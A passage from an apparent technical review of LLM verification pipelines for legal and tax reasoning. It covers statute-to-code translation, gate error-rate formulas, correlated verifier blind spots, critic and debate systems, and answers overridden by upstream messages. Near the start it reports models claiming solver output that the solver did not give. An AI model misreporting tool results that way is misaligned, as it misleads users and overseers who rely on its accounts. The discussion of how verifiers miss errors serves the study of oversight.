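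*Know Your Limits* (2026) found fabricated premises in legal translations, such as unsupported assumptions about harm. Models also presented definite results as solver output when running the code actually gave "neutral". A pipeline can prevent this second error by having ordinary software run the solver and pass on its output. In other cases the solver was right and the model's informal reasoning was wrong, so a disagreement between them doesn't show which is right.

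### Programs built from tax statutes

*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) introduces a translation pipeline called SOLAR and tests it on the SARA tax cases, which the pair later used for their contradiction experiment. In the first stage, agents extract concepts and rules from the statute, combine them into a fixed vocabulary, and write a Python calculator. They revise their work until it solves a set of training cases. In the second stage, another agent expresses a new case in that vocabulary, an SMT solver derives further facts, and the calculator works out the tax.

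In one case, Alice's husband died in January 2017, and in 2019 she keeps a home for their son. The solver concludes that she is a "surviving spouse", who pays tax at the rates for married couples, based on the facts that her spouse has died and she maintains a household for a dependent. The result is correct, but US law limits this status to the two years after the year of death, and the published derivation uses no date. If the solver's rule has no time limit, it would wrongly give the same status to a widow whose husband died in 2010.

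SOLAR helped weaker models most. Models without built-in step-by-step reasoning averaged 18.8% when they calculated the tax directly, 58.3% when they wrote Python code for each case, and 76.4% with SOLAR, counting any amount within 10% of the correct tax as correct. Part of that gain came from a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, which had written the vocabulary and rules for all of them. SOLAR lowered the scores of the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini from 91.7% to 87.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 82.3% to 77.1%, while writing their own Python raised both above 93%.

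Many failures came from the translation. The vocabulary had no term for itemised deductions, so the agent recorded Alice's income but dropped her four deductions, and the program overstated her tax. In other cases the agent recorded that a couple filed jointly but not that they were married to each other, so the calculator didn't combine their incomes. The solver could not detect either mistake, but a person could by comparing the recorded facts with the original case.

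### Using a program to check an answer

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 100 SARA cases and required the tax to be correct to the nearest dollar. A model either calculated the tax directly or translated the statutes and facts into Prolog. If the Prolog program failed or took more than ten seconds, the system abstained.

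When OpenAI's o3 wrote Prolog, its correct answers rose from 56 to 75 and its wrong answers fell from 44 to 15. GPT-5's wrong answers also fell, from 24 to 13, but it abstained on 34 cases and its correct answers fell from 76 to 53. Abstaining when a program fails removes only the translations that don't run, so the remaining wrong answers came from programs that ran without raising an error.

The researchers also accepted an answer only when the direct calculation and the program agreed, so the program acted as a verifier. Comparing those results with the direct answers alone gives approximate error rates, assuming the direct answers were similar in both runs. In some runs, people had already translated the statutes, and the model translated only the facts, with five similar solved cases as examples.

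| Model | Who translated the statutes | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | The model | 34 of 44 | 4 of 56 |
| GPT-5 | The model | 18 of 24 | 30 of 76 |
| GPT-4.1 | The model | 46 of 52 | 21 of 48 |
| o3 | People | 39 of 44 | 5 of 56 |
| GPT-5 | People | 19 of 24 | 5 of 76 |
| GPT-4.1 | People | 52 of 52 | 1 of 48 |

These are strong results for a verifier, especially with human translations. They also fit the earlier point that agreement is better evidence when a question has more possible answers. Two independent mistakes will seldom produce the same tax to the dollar, while two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree.

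The test favours the method. SARA's statutes were edited to remove ambiguity, so the cases hardly test open-textured terms. Its correct answers were also calculated with the same Prolog rules that the models received in the "People" runs, so if those rules misstate the tax code, the answer key repeats the mistake and the program is still marked correct. None of the 47 answers that GPT-4.1's combined system released were wrong, but with so few answers, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

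Jurayj and colleagues also calculated the cost of mistakes and abstentions. They charged the provider the full amount of any overstated tax, a 20% penalty on substantial understatements, and $270 for each abstention, the average American's filing cost. GPT-5 with human-translated statutes cost $15.78 per case. Requiring two such runs to agree cut wrong answers from nine to six but doubled abstentions to ten, raising the cost to $29.28 per case. A stricter check can therefore cost more overall even when it lets fewer errors through.

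### Testing a translation against known results

Translating statutes by hand is expensive, so the quality of automatic translation matters. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) translated US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language for programs and proofs. Each computed box on a form becomes its own function. Their system runs the program on completed tax returns, compares every box with the expected value, and has a language model rewrite any function that gives a wrong result. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on unseen returns prepared by professional accountants.

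With GPT-6, the program got every return right. The same model got 66% right when it worked from the instructions and a web search without writing a program. The comparison is approximate because the percentages suggest about 50 returns for the direct runs and 40 for the programs, although the stated number is 51. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap in accuracy.

Box-by-box repair was not always necessary for success. GPT-6 also reached 100% with ordinary debugging, in which the model revises its program after receiving the test results. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% with ordinary debugging and 85% with box-by-box repair, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% with ordinary debugging and 95% with box-by-box repair. The strongest results all came from a capable model that could run its program and check where it failed.

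Passing such tests doesn't prove that a program matches the law, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. For example, most taxpayers can deduct up to $40,000 in state and local taxes for 2025. The limit shrinks by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. A program that left out the $10,000 minimum would still give the right result for any unmarried taxpayer with an income below $600,000. The tests would expose the mistake only if they included someone with a higher income who had paid more state and local tax than the program allowed them to deduct.

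Tax forms are also unusually easy to translate into code. Officials have already interpreted the statute and reduced it to boxes and instructions, and the test supplied the taxpayer's details instead of a client's story. Officials have no comparable form for deciding whether a two-year phone contract is a daily necessity. A program for Article 9 should stop at that term and refer the question to a lawyer.

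## How errors get past or arise from a weak verifier

A wrong answer reaches the client if the verifier accepts it. The verifier can also cause an error by rejecting a correct answer, if the generator then replaces it with a wrong one. How often each happens depends on the verifier's error rates, the generator, and how the system handles rejected answers.

### When the gate abstains

Let e be the share of the generator's answers that are faulty, d the verifier's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. As a share of all answers, the verifier accepts e(1 − d) that are faulty and (1 − e)(1 − f) that are sound. If the gate withholds everything else, the error rate among released answers is

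e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose the generator gets 20% of answers wrong (e = 0.20), and the verifier rejects 80% of faulty answers (d = 0.80) and 5% of sound ones (f = 0.05). Of 1,000 answers, 200 are faulty, and the verifier accepts 40 of them along with 760 of the 800 sound ones. The error rate falls from 20% across all answers to 5% among those accepted, but 200 questions go unanswered, including 40 that the generator had got right.

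An abstaining gate lowers the error rate whenever d is greater than f, so even a poor verifier helps a little. With e = 0.10, d = 0.30 and f = 0.20, the error rate falls from 10% to 8.9%, but the gate withholds 21% of the answers.

A verifier's detection rate also depends on the generator, because some generators make errors that are harder to spot. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini check school mathematics answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4o mini's false pass rate was 12% for the smallest generator (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% for one with 14 billion. Song and colleagues found the same pattern. In the first example above, suppose a new generator halves e to 0.10 but its subtler errors cut d to 0.45. The error rate among released answers would rise from 5% to 6%.

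A stronger verifier can catch more errors, but it can also reject correct answers. On harder mathematics, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 cut the share of wrong answers that passed from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

The errors a verifier misses don't show up in its own verdicts. In another test, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a generator on a stronger model's answers to the questions it had failed. Judging by the verdicts of the verifier, GPT-4o mini, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong at every stage of the retraining, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

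### When the gate orders a revision

Revision adds two more rates. The miscorrection rate m is the chance that revising a faulty answer yields another wrong one, and h is the chance that revising a sound answer spoils it. If the gate sends every flagged answer back once and releases the result, the final error rate is

e(1 − d) + edm + (1 − e)fh

The three terms are the faulty answers that the verifier missed, those it caught but the generator failed to fix, and the sound answers that the generator spoiled after a false alarm. Subtracting this total from e gives the improvement:

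e − [e(1 − d) + edm + (1 − e)fh] = ed(1 − m) − (1 − e)fh

Revision therefore breaks even when the errors it repairs equal the errors it creates:

ed(1 − m) = (1 − e)fh

Take the poor verifier again, with e = 0.10, d = 0.30 and f = 0.20, and suppose that m = 0.70 and h = 0.50. For 1,000 answers:

| | Answers | Flagged | Wrong after revision | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty at first | 100 | 30 | 21 | 91 |
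| Sound at first | 900 | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 210 | 111 | 181 |

The error rate rises from 10% to 18.1%, whereas the same verifier slightly improved the output when the gate abstained. Checking the revised answers again helps only partly. If the verifier has the same rates on them and the gate withholds any that the verifier flags this time, 15.6% of the released answers are still wrong.

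With the same m and h, the better verifier (e = 0.20, d = 0.80, f = 0.05) reduces errors only from 20% to 17.2%. Abstention reduced them to 5% but left a fifth of the questions unanswered.

The break-even condition can also be written as a rule for the gate. Revision helps only if the chance that a flagged answer is actually right is below

(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + h]

which is 37.5% in these examples. Of the poor verifier's 210 flagged answers, 180 were right, or 86%, so the gate should have left them alone or abstained. Only 20% of the better verifier's flagged answers were right. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive the same threshold for deciding when a pipeline should stop revising.

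### Why good generators have more to lose

When the generator is accurate, the system has few wrong answers to repair and many right answers it could spoil. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that, when 75% of the first answers are right, the system improves overall accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it repairs is more than three times the share of right answers it spoils. When 95% are right, the ratio must be more than 19.

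Reitich applies this to an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems. After it reviewed its own answers, only 183 were right. It had only nine errors to correct, and it must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones.

Results in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) show the same effect in two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Each model reconsidered all its answers, with no verifier to select which ones to revisit, and corrected 35% of its wrong ones. On school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model also made 19% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy rose from 17% to 43% because it had so few right answers to lose. On yes-or-no reading questions, the 70-billion-parameter model made only 5% of its right answers wrong, but it lost about one point of accuracy because it had started at 89%.

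Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test that Zhang examined. On the reading questions, all five revision instructions that Zhang compared lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it least. Forceful instructions to switch answers made more right answers wrong without correcting enough wrong ones to compensate. A gate may therefore have a higher h if its prompt to the generator is "this is wrong, fix it" rather than a request to reconsider.

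### How often revisions fail

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured how often models were wrong after changing an answer. It covered 14 combinations of a model, a mathematics or science test, and a method. In some combinations, three copies of a model debated over five rounds, and in others one model reviewed its own answer. The new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of the changes.

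The eight debate groups were:

| Model and test | Changes that gave a wrong answer | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | 94% | 42.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1, competition mathematics | 84% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, hard mathematics | 80% | 67.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 79% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard mathematics | 73% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
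| GPT-4.1, graduate science | 67% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard mathematics | 64% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, graduate science | 53% | 68.6% | 74.1% |

Debate can raise accuracy even when most changes give a wrong answer, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points on competition mathematics although 84% of its changes gave a wrong answer. Most of that gain came in the first round, and Nilayam and colleagues think majority voting among the copies may explain it.

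The 53% to 94% range also overstates m, because it includes right answers that became wrong. Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of all changes were to right answers, but their figures suggest far more. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers on graduate science, it changed 126 of about 580, and 43 of those changes produced a right answer. Those 43 should have raised accuracy by about seven points, but accuracy fell by two, so about 55 right answers must have become wrong or unreadable. On that calculation, m was roughly 40% to 50% on this test, rather than the published 66%.

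Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, give cleaner evidence on m because they told models truthfully which answers were wrong. The models had to choose which of four explanations gave the reasoning behind a given answer to a mathematics problem. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, fixed 17% to 41% of their errors, so m was between 59% and 83% even with perfect detection. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed at random among the other three would have fixed 33%. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large fixed about half that many, perhaps because they often kept their first answer.

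These models were told only that their answers were wrong. A legal verifier can also tell the generator that Article 21 blocks the cancellation, which should make a correct revision much more likely. But extra material can mislead the generator. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when working alone, and 100 when the request included material written by another model.

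A weak helper can be especially harmful to a strong generator. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by a Mistral model that was much worse at arithmetic, Llama fixed 32 errors but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, it fixed 263 errors and changed 10 right answers to wrong ones. The helpers supplied solutions rather than objections, so the experiment only suggests what a weak verifier's comments might do.

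Repeated revision can compound the damage. If a pipeline keeps revising every answer and m and h stay constant, the share of right answers moves towards the threshold (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + h] from any starting point. Wu and colleagues tested small, older models in deliberately difficult conditions, such as mismatched instructions, and found values of h between 62% and 94% in six of eight settings. In one of them, five rounds of revision cut the share of right answers from 70% to 12%, while a rule that stopped revision when another round was likely to do harm kept the share at 72%. In a more favourable setting, five rounds raised the share from 74% to 87.5%. A fixed limit on rounds can therefore allow too many for one pipeline and too few for another.

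No experiment here measured m or h on legal questions. To estimate them, a developer would have to record whether each answer was right before and after revision, since the change in overall accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right answers were made wrong.

### When verifiers miss the same errors

Developers may respond to a weak verifier by adding another and releasing only answers that both accept. If each misses 20% of faulty answers and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. For two verifiers with the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses, the joint miss rate is

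p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two verifiers each miss 20% of errors (p = 0.20) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both miss 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%, of errors. The second verifier then catches only 40% of the errors the first missed, compared with 80% if their misses were independent.

Verifiers' misses can be correlated simply because some errors are harder to detect than others. In PARCEL, all seven models passed unsupported claims more often than contradicted ones. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving each faulty answer its own chance of fooling a verifier. If one faulty answer in nine fools every verifier, and each verifier independently misses a tenth of the others, then each verifier misses 20% of faulty answers overall, and the correlation between any two verifiers' misses is exactly 0.5. More than half of the errors that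 survive the first check will also get past every later verifier.

The next table applies these rates to a generator that gets 20% of answers wrong. Each verifier also independently rejects 5% of correct answers, and the gate releases only answers that every verifier accepts.

| Number of verifiers | Released answers that are faulty, if misses are independent | Released answers that are faulty, with the shared blind spot | Share of answers released, with the shared blind spot |
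|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 71% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 4.4% | 50% |

When verifiers share a blind spot, adding a third helps very little, and ten do worse than two, because the errors they can't detect keep passing while each new verifier removes more sound answers. Han proves that extra checks can eventually do harm even when a single check is useful, and recommends verifiers that use a different model family, tool or source of evidence.

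A verifier is likely to share the generator's blind spots when both are the same model. Han cites a test of 14 open models that, on average, missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when they came from another source.

### How correlated models are in practice

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from hundreds of models on two large collections of multiple-choice questions. In one collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In the other, which had more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using two accurate models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent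 checks.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A verifier that solves the legal question itself and compares the results has the same weakness.

Agreement on the same wrong option isn't the ρ in the formula, which concerns whether two verifiers err on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that more directly. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

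n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

so the nine were worth about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

The task resembles legal entailment, but some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. The correct label was whichever one most of 100 people chose, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten open models that picked the better of two responses, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. If those correlations applied to missed errors, two verifiers that each miss 20% of errors would both miss about 10% at Kohli's figure and 7% at 0.21.

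Legal questions can produce even stronger agreement on wrong answers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat the vote with 90.5%. Shared errors don't account for the whole difference, since the vote included much weaker models.

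Adding judges sometimes helps. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models can select correct reasoning better than a process reward model does. It distinguishes models that fail on the same questions from models that also give the same wrong answer. If the wrong answers differ, the gate can at least detect the disagreement. As with the tax calculations, this is a reason to compare specific conclusions rather than yes-or-no verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%.

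### Shared evidence

Even verifiers built on unrelated models can make the same mistake if they read the same incomplete material. If the retrieval agent misses Article 21 in the case of the father's car, two verifiers from different companies can both accept the wrong advice, and their agreement doesn't show whether an article is missing.

Results from a competition on Japanese bar exam questions suggest that the accuracy of a vote among models depends on the legal articles they are given. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes a system that combined the votes of nine models from three families. When the organisers supplied the relevant articles, the system got 96.3% of 82 questions right and won. When the system had to find the articles itself,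 the nine-model vote got 71 of 82 questions right, while one of the stronger models working alone got 75. Alshehri and colleagues say irrelevant articles in the search results misled the weaker models, though a difference of four questions could be chance.

Mixing model families did bring some variety. Models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of the questions, compared with 11.4% for models from the same family.

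Shared evidence also makes unanimous votes less trustworthy than they look. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) consider nine imaginary agents that vote yes or no and are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2% of cases. If the shared evidence is misleading in a tenth of cases, and each agent is wrong 90% of the time in those cases and 20% of the time in the rest, the majority is wrong in almost 12% of all cases, and 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

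This changes which answers should be checked again. A developer might send close votes to an extra verifier and release unanimous ones. In this example, that leaves 10.0% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.4% when the same number of cases is checked at random and 6.7% when unanimous votes are checked first. If misleading evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time instead of 90%, checking close votes becomes the best of the three policies. A developer would need to review a sample of real verdicts to know which situation applies.

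These gains assume that the extra verifier is wrong only 2% of the time even when the shared evidence is misleading, so it must have some other way to find the truth. In the version with 80% error, if the extra verifier is also wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, checking every case leaves 11.8% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than the 11.6% with no check. In the case of the father's car, the extra verifier would need to run its own search of the Civil Code for exceptions to Article 9.

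## Experiments on agents that review and revise each other's work

Few developers have measured how often revising a legal answer corrects it or makes it worse, but researchers have built whole pipelines and compared their scores. Interpreting these comparisons requires care, because systems with different numbers of agents usually also differ in their prompts, training or source material.

### A critic with no power over the gate

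In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a drafter and a critic on 185 questions from existing legal benchmarks. Both agents ran on the same open model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-2. The drafter received a question and eight retrieved passages. It wrote a conclusion, a rule, an explanation, an application and the conclusion again, and had to follow each claim with a marker identifying a passage. In a separate conversation, the critic split the draft into claims and labeled each one as supported, partly supported, unsupported or attached to the wrong passage.

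An answer counted as strictly correct if Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, found its conclusion right and if a program could match every marker to one of the eight passages. This criterion doesn't test whether the passages support the claims.

GANDR's gate is a simple program that releases a draft if it has its five parts in the right order, regardless of the critic's verdict. Qian and colleagues ran each question five times, and the gate released the first draft in 98.6% of the 925 runs. The other 13 runs used up their three rounds, and the system returned those answers marked as failed. Rewriting never turned a failing draft into a passing one, so the critic had almost no opportunity to make the answers more accurate.

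| System | Right conclusion | Strictly correct | Strictly correct, forgiving citation format |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, plain prompt | 57.3% | 38.4% | 56.2% |
| One call, better retrieval | 60.5% | 43.2% | 60.0% |
| One call, five-part structure and self-check list | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Researcher and writer | 58.4% | 21.6% | 34.6% |
| Plan, draft, review, rewrite | 51.4% | 21.6% | 38.4% |
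| GANDR | 71.9% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| GANDR, release depends on the critic's checks | 49.2% | 48.1% | Not reported |

For the version in the last row, the gate released a draft only if the critic's tool had verified at least 95% of its claims, so a draft with fewer than 20 claims failed if even one was unverified. Only 3.6% of runs ended in the first round, and 92.7% never produced a draft that passed. Qian and colleagues scored the last draft anyway, so the drop to 48.1% reflects worse answers rather than refusals.

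If the first drafts were about as good in both versions, the rewrites must have spoiled at least 32% of the answers that had reached the right conclusion, and more if they also repaired some wrong ones. The break-even condition predicts this harm when a verifier sends back too many sound answers.

The design of the rewrite step may have made the loss of good answers worse. The published rewrite prompt contains the question, the passages and the critic's instructions, but not the earlier draft. An instruction to fix "assertion 3" is therefore of little use, because the drafter can't see that assertion. A pipeline that supplied the draft might lose fewer good answers.

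GANDR's lead over the third system in the table also has little to do with the critic. GANDR nearly always released its first draft, so the comparison is effectively between two single calls with the same five-part structure. The third system's prompt ended with a six-line self-check list, which GANDR's drafter didn't receive. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that removing the list may explain part of the gain. The 20 employment law questions accounted for 11 of the 21 questions in GANDR's net lead. On constitutional law, GANDR scored 55% and the third system 80%. With three other models, GANDR's lead shrank to between 3.2 and 6.5 points.

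### What the critic's audit is good for

The critic can still help a lawyer who reads the released answer. In one example, the question is whether a marketing agreement covers the ownership of intellectual property. The draft answer is no, and it cites a clause about revenue sharing. The critic labels this claim unsupported, and the gate releases the answer with the label attached, so the lawyer knows which claim to check. She may find that it is true, since a claim that a contract omits a topic can be correct even though no single clause can prove it. If the gate required a rewrite whenever the critic found a claim unsupported, it would have sent back an answer that may be correct.

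Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the critic's labels. They agreed with each other on 131 claims, and about 80% of the critic's flags in that group were justified. The critic had flagged 88% of the claims that the annotators questioned, but it would probably catch a smaller share in ordinary use, because the sample had equal numbers of claims for each of the critic's four labels and so about three quarters of them were claims it had flagged.

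The published rates imply that the annotators questioned about 11 of the 35 claims the critic had called supported. If the critic normally approved 80% of claims and made mistakes at the same rates, it would catch only about 40% of the questionable claims.

### Why two multi-agent systems scored 21.6%

The two systems that scored 21.6% used the default set-ups of CrewAI and LangGraph, two popular frameworks for building agents. The researcher-and-writer system reached the right conclusion about as often as a single plain model call, and the other system's rate was six percentage points lower. Both systems' strict scores were low mainly because of their citations.

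In the CrewAI system, the researcher agent passed on names of legal doctrines instead of the identifiers of retrieved passages, and the writer agent put these names into correctly formatted markers as if they were identifiers. In the LangGraph system, the model added subsection numbers and extra brackets to real identifiers. The system's review step had instructions to look for malformed markers, but many remained.

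Qian and colleagues then rescored every answer, ignoring differences in brackets and accepting identifiers with extra suffixes. This removed almost all of the plain call's citation penalty, but the two multi-agent systems still lost 24 and 13 points for citations that matched no passage. An invented identifier is a more serious error than a stray bracket because readers can't use it to find the source.

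These results show that extra steps can corrupt citations, but not that several agents reason worse than one, since neither system received the five-part structure that GANDR's drafter used. A program that looked up each identifier before release would have caught the invented identifiers without another model.

### Self-review on the Japanese bar exam

*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice part of the 2024 exam. To pass, candidates need 93 of 175 points and at least 40% in each of three subjects. Many questions require judging several statements. One wrong judgment usually loses two points, and a second loses the question's remaining points.

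For self-review, the model received the question again with its own answer and an instruction to change the answer only if it was clearly wrong. The scores are averages of three runs:

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Without self-review | With self-review |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, five examples in the prompt | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Trained on separate true-or-false statements | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Trained on past questions in the exam's format | 92.3 | 94.7 |
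| Chain of four agents, one shared model | 75.7 | Not tested |
| Chain of four agents, each trained separately | 71.0 | Not tested |

Self-review raised all three scores and took the best version past the pass mark. But training on past exams had already added 24 points, ten times as much as the final self-review did. Judging by the reported accuracy, that review produced about two more fully correct answers out of 77.

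One of those corrections involved a man who pays a shopkeeper with counterfeit money. The trained model had accepted a statement that he commits both fraud and the offence of using counterfeit currency. On review it rejected the statement, in line with the answer key, and its score for the question rose from two points to four.

Some of the larger gains probably came from correcting the format of answers. For example, the model trained on true-or-false statements answered a question about three statements with four digits. After review it gave three digits, but two were still wrong. Ordinary code could have detected the extra digit. In Shin's examples, that revised answer gets one point while an identical answer from another version gets none, so a margin of 1.7 points over the pass mark deserves some caution.

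All four agents in the shared-model chain used the same trained version of GPT-4.1 that scored 92.3 by itself, so a weaker model can't explain the drop to 75.7. In the other chain, Shin trained each agent separately with prompts for its role, so the training differed.

However, the agents split up the work of answering a question, and none of them checked the answer. One agent chose past exam questions that seemed relevant, and another, called the verifier, discarded those that weren't. A third extracted general rules from the remaining questions, and the fourth used those rules to answer the new question. The experiment therefore tested whether rules drawn from past exams help a trained model, and it can't show whether a model reviews its own answers better than another agent would.

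Shin attributes the chain's low scores to errors that build up from agent to agent. This is plausible, but Shin doesn't report each agent's accuracy. The training may also have suited the roles poorly, because it taught the model to give exam answers and three of the four roles required something else. Adding the same self-review step to the end of the chain would have made the comparison fairer.

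### Debate about statutes

Agents in a debate review each other's answers. In L-MAD, Nguyen and colleagues tested debate on 264 yes-or-no questions from three years of the Japanese legal entailment competition, giving the agents the relevant legal articles. Three copies of a model took roles such as a judge and two opposing lawyers. In one version, they discussed the question for a fixed number of rounds and then voted. In the other, they continued until enough of them agreed or they ran out of turns.

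| Model | One answer | Best single-agent method | Debate, then vote | Debate until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 83.5% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

Debate helped two of the models, didn't help the strongest and hurt the weakest. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, because Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size but debate affected them differently. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that agents need a minimum skill level before they can correct each other.

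It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the discussion. The single-agent methods included a vote among three answers, but at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated answers very similar. The debates also used more calls and gave the agents different roles. In both of the successful debates that Nguyen and colleagues print, the first agent gave the right answer before any other agent had replied, so those two successes may be due more to the roles or to chance than to debate. A vote without discussion among agents with the same roles as in the debates would help separate these explanations.

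One of the failures concerns Article 136 of the Civil Code. Under this article, a borrower who has until December to repay a loan has the benefit of a time limit and can waive it by paying early, but the waiver may not harm the other party's interests. The question was whether this means the benefit can't be waived when a waiver would harm the other party. The correct answer is "No", because the article limits the effects of a waiver without forbidding it. On the usual reading, the borrower may pay early but must compensate the lender for the loss.

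The first agent answered "Yes" because the statement seemed to reflect the exception in the article. The second read this answer and agreed that the statement mirrored the exception. The third also agreed, calling the statement a direct restatement. In the second round the agents repeated their agreement, and the system returned "Yes". Only the first agent had answered before reading another agent's view.

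More discussion can also overturn a right answer. Under Article 357, a creditor who holds land or a building as a pledge pays the property's management costs. The three agents had to decide whether this rule applies unless the contract provides otherwise, and all of them correctly answered "Yes" in the first round. In the second round, one objected that Article 357 contains no exception for contracts. The other two accepted the objection, and the final answer was "No".

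The objection was accurate about the wording of Article 357, but the exception is in Article 359, which the printed example doesn't include. An agent could have answered the objection by searching the neighbouring articles, but not by going through another round with the same text.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, accuracy tended to fall as the number of rounds increased from one to five, and rose modestly as the number of agents increased from two to five. They suggest automating unanimous answers and sending split votes to a lawyer. For the mid-level models they describe, answers were right 48% of the time when the vote was split and about 70% when it was unanimous. A split vote is a useful warning, but with about 30% of unanimous answers wrong, a law firm could hardly release them unchecked.

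### How a wrong draft changes a right answer

The agents in the Article 357 debate abandoned a correct answer after reading an objection. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect outside law in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One model answered a question and passed its answer to a second model, which also received good evidence of its own. The tasks were writing database queries, combining facts from several documents, and reading comprehension. The researchers compared the second model's answers with and without the first model's answer. They tested five models in the second role, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

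The second model could find the right answer by itself in 2,667 cases. The message led it to a wrong answer in 297 of these (11%), and in up to 32% for one combination of model and test. The message was right in many of the 2,667 cases, so wrong messages caused errors more often than the 11% suggests. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the reversals and found that the second model had copied the wrong answer from the message in 77.

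An extra call without a message caused far fewer reversals. On the database queries, GPT-4o mini changed 17 right answers to wrong ones after reading a message, but only two after a matching call without one. The problem remained when the model answered before seeing the message, when the message was labelled as unverified, and when the model was told to give priority to the evidence. In many of the written explanations, the model cited the right evidence but still adopted the wrong answer.

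A legal verifier that reads Article 9 alongside a draft is in a similar position to the second model in these tests. Hiding the generator's reasoning may not be enough to protect the verifier, because in four of nine tests, changing only the stated conclusion significantly changed the second model's answers. Withholding the whole draft also has a drawback. When the first model was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points on the tests for which Gong and colleagues report this. Across all questions, the help and harm from the first model's messages almost cancelled out.

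The experiment used short answers and evidence that contained everything needed, so its percentages may not apply to a verifier that reads a long brief with incomplete research.

### Errors along a chain

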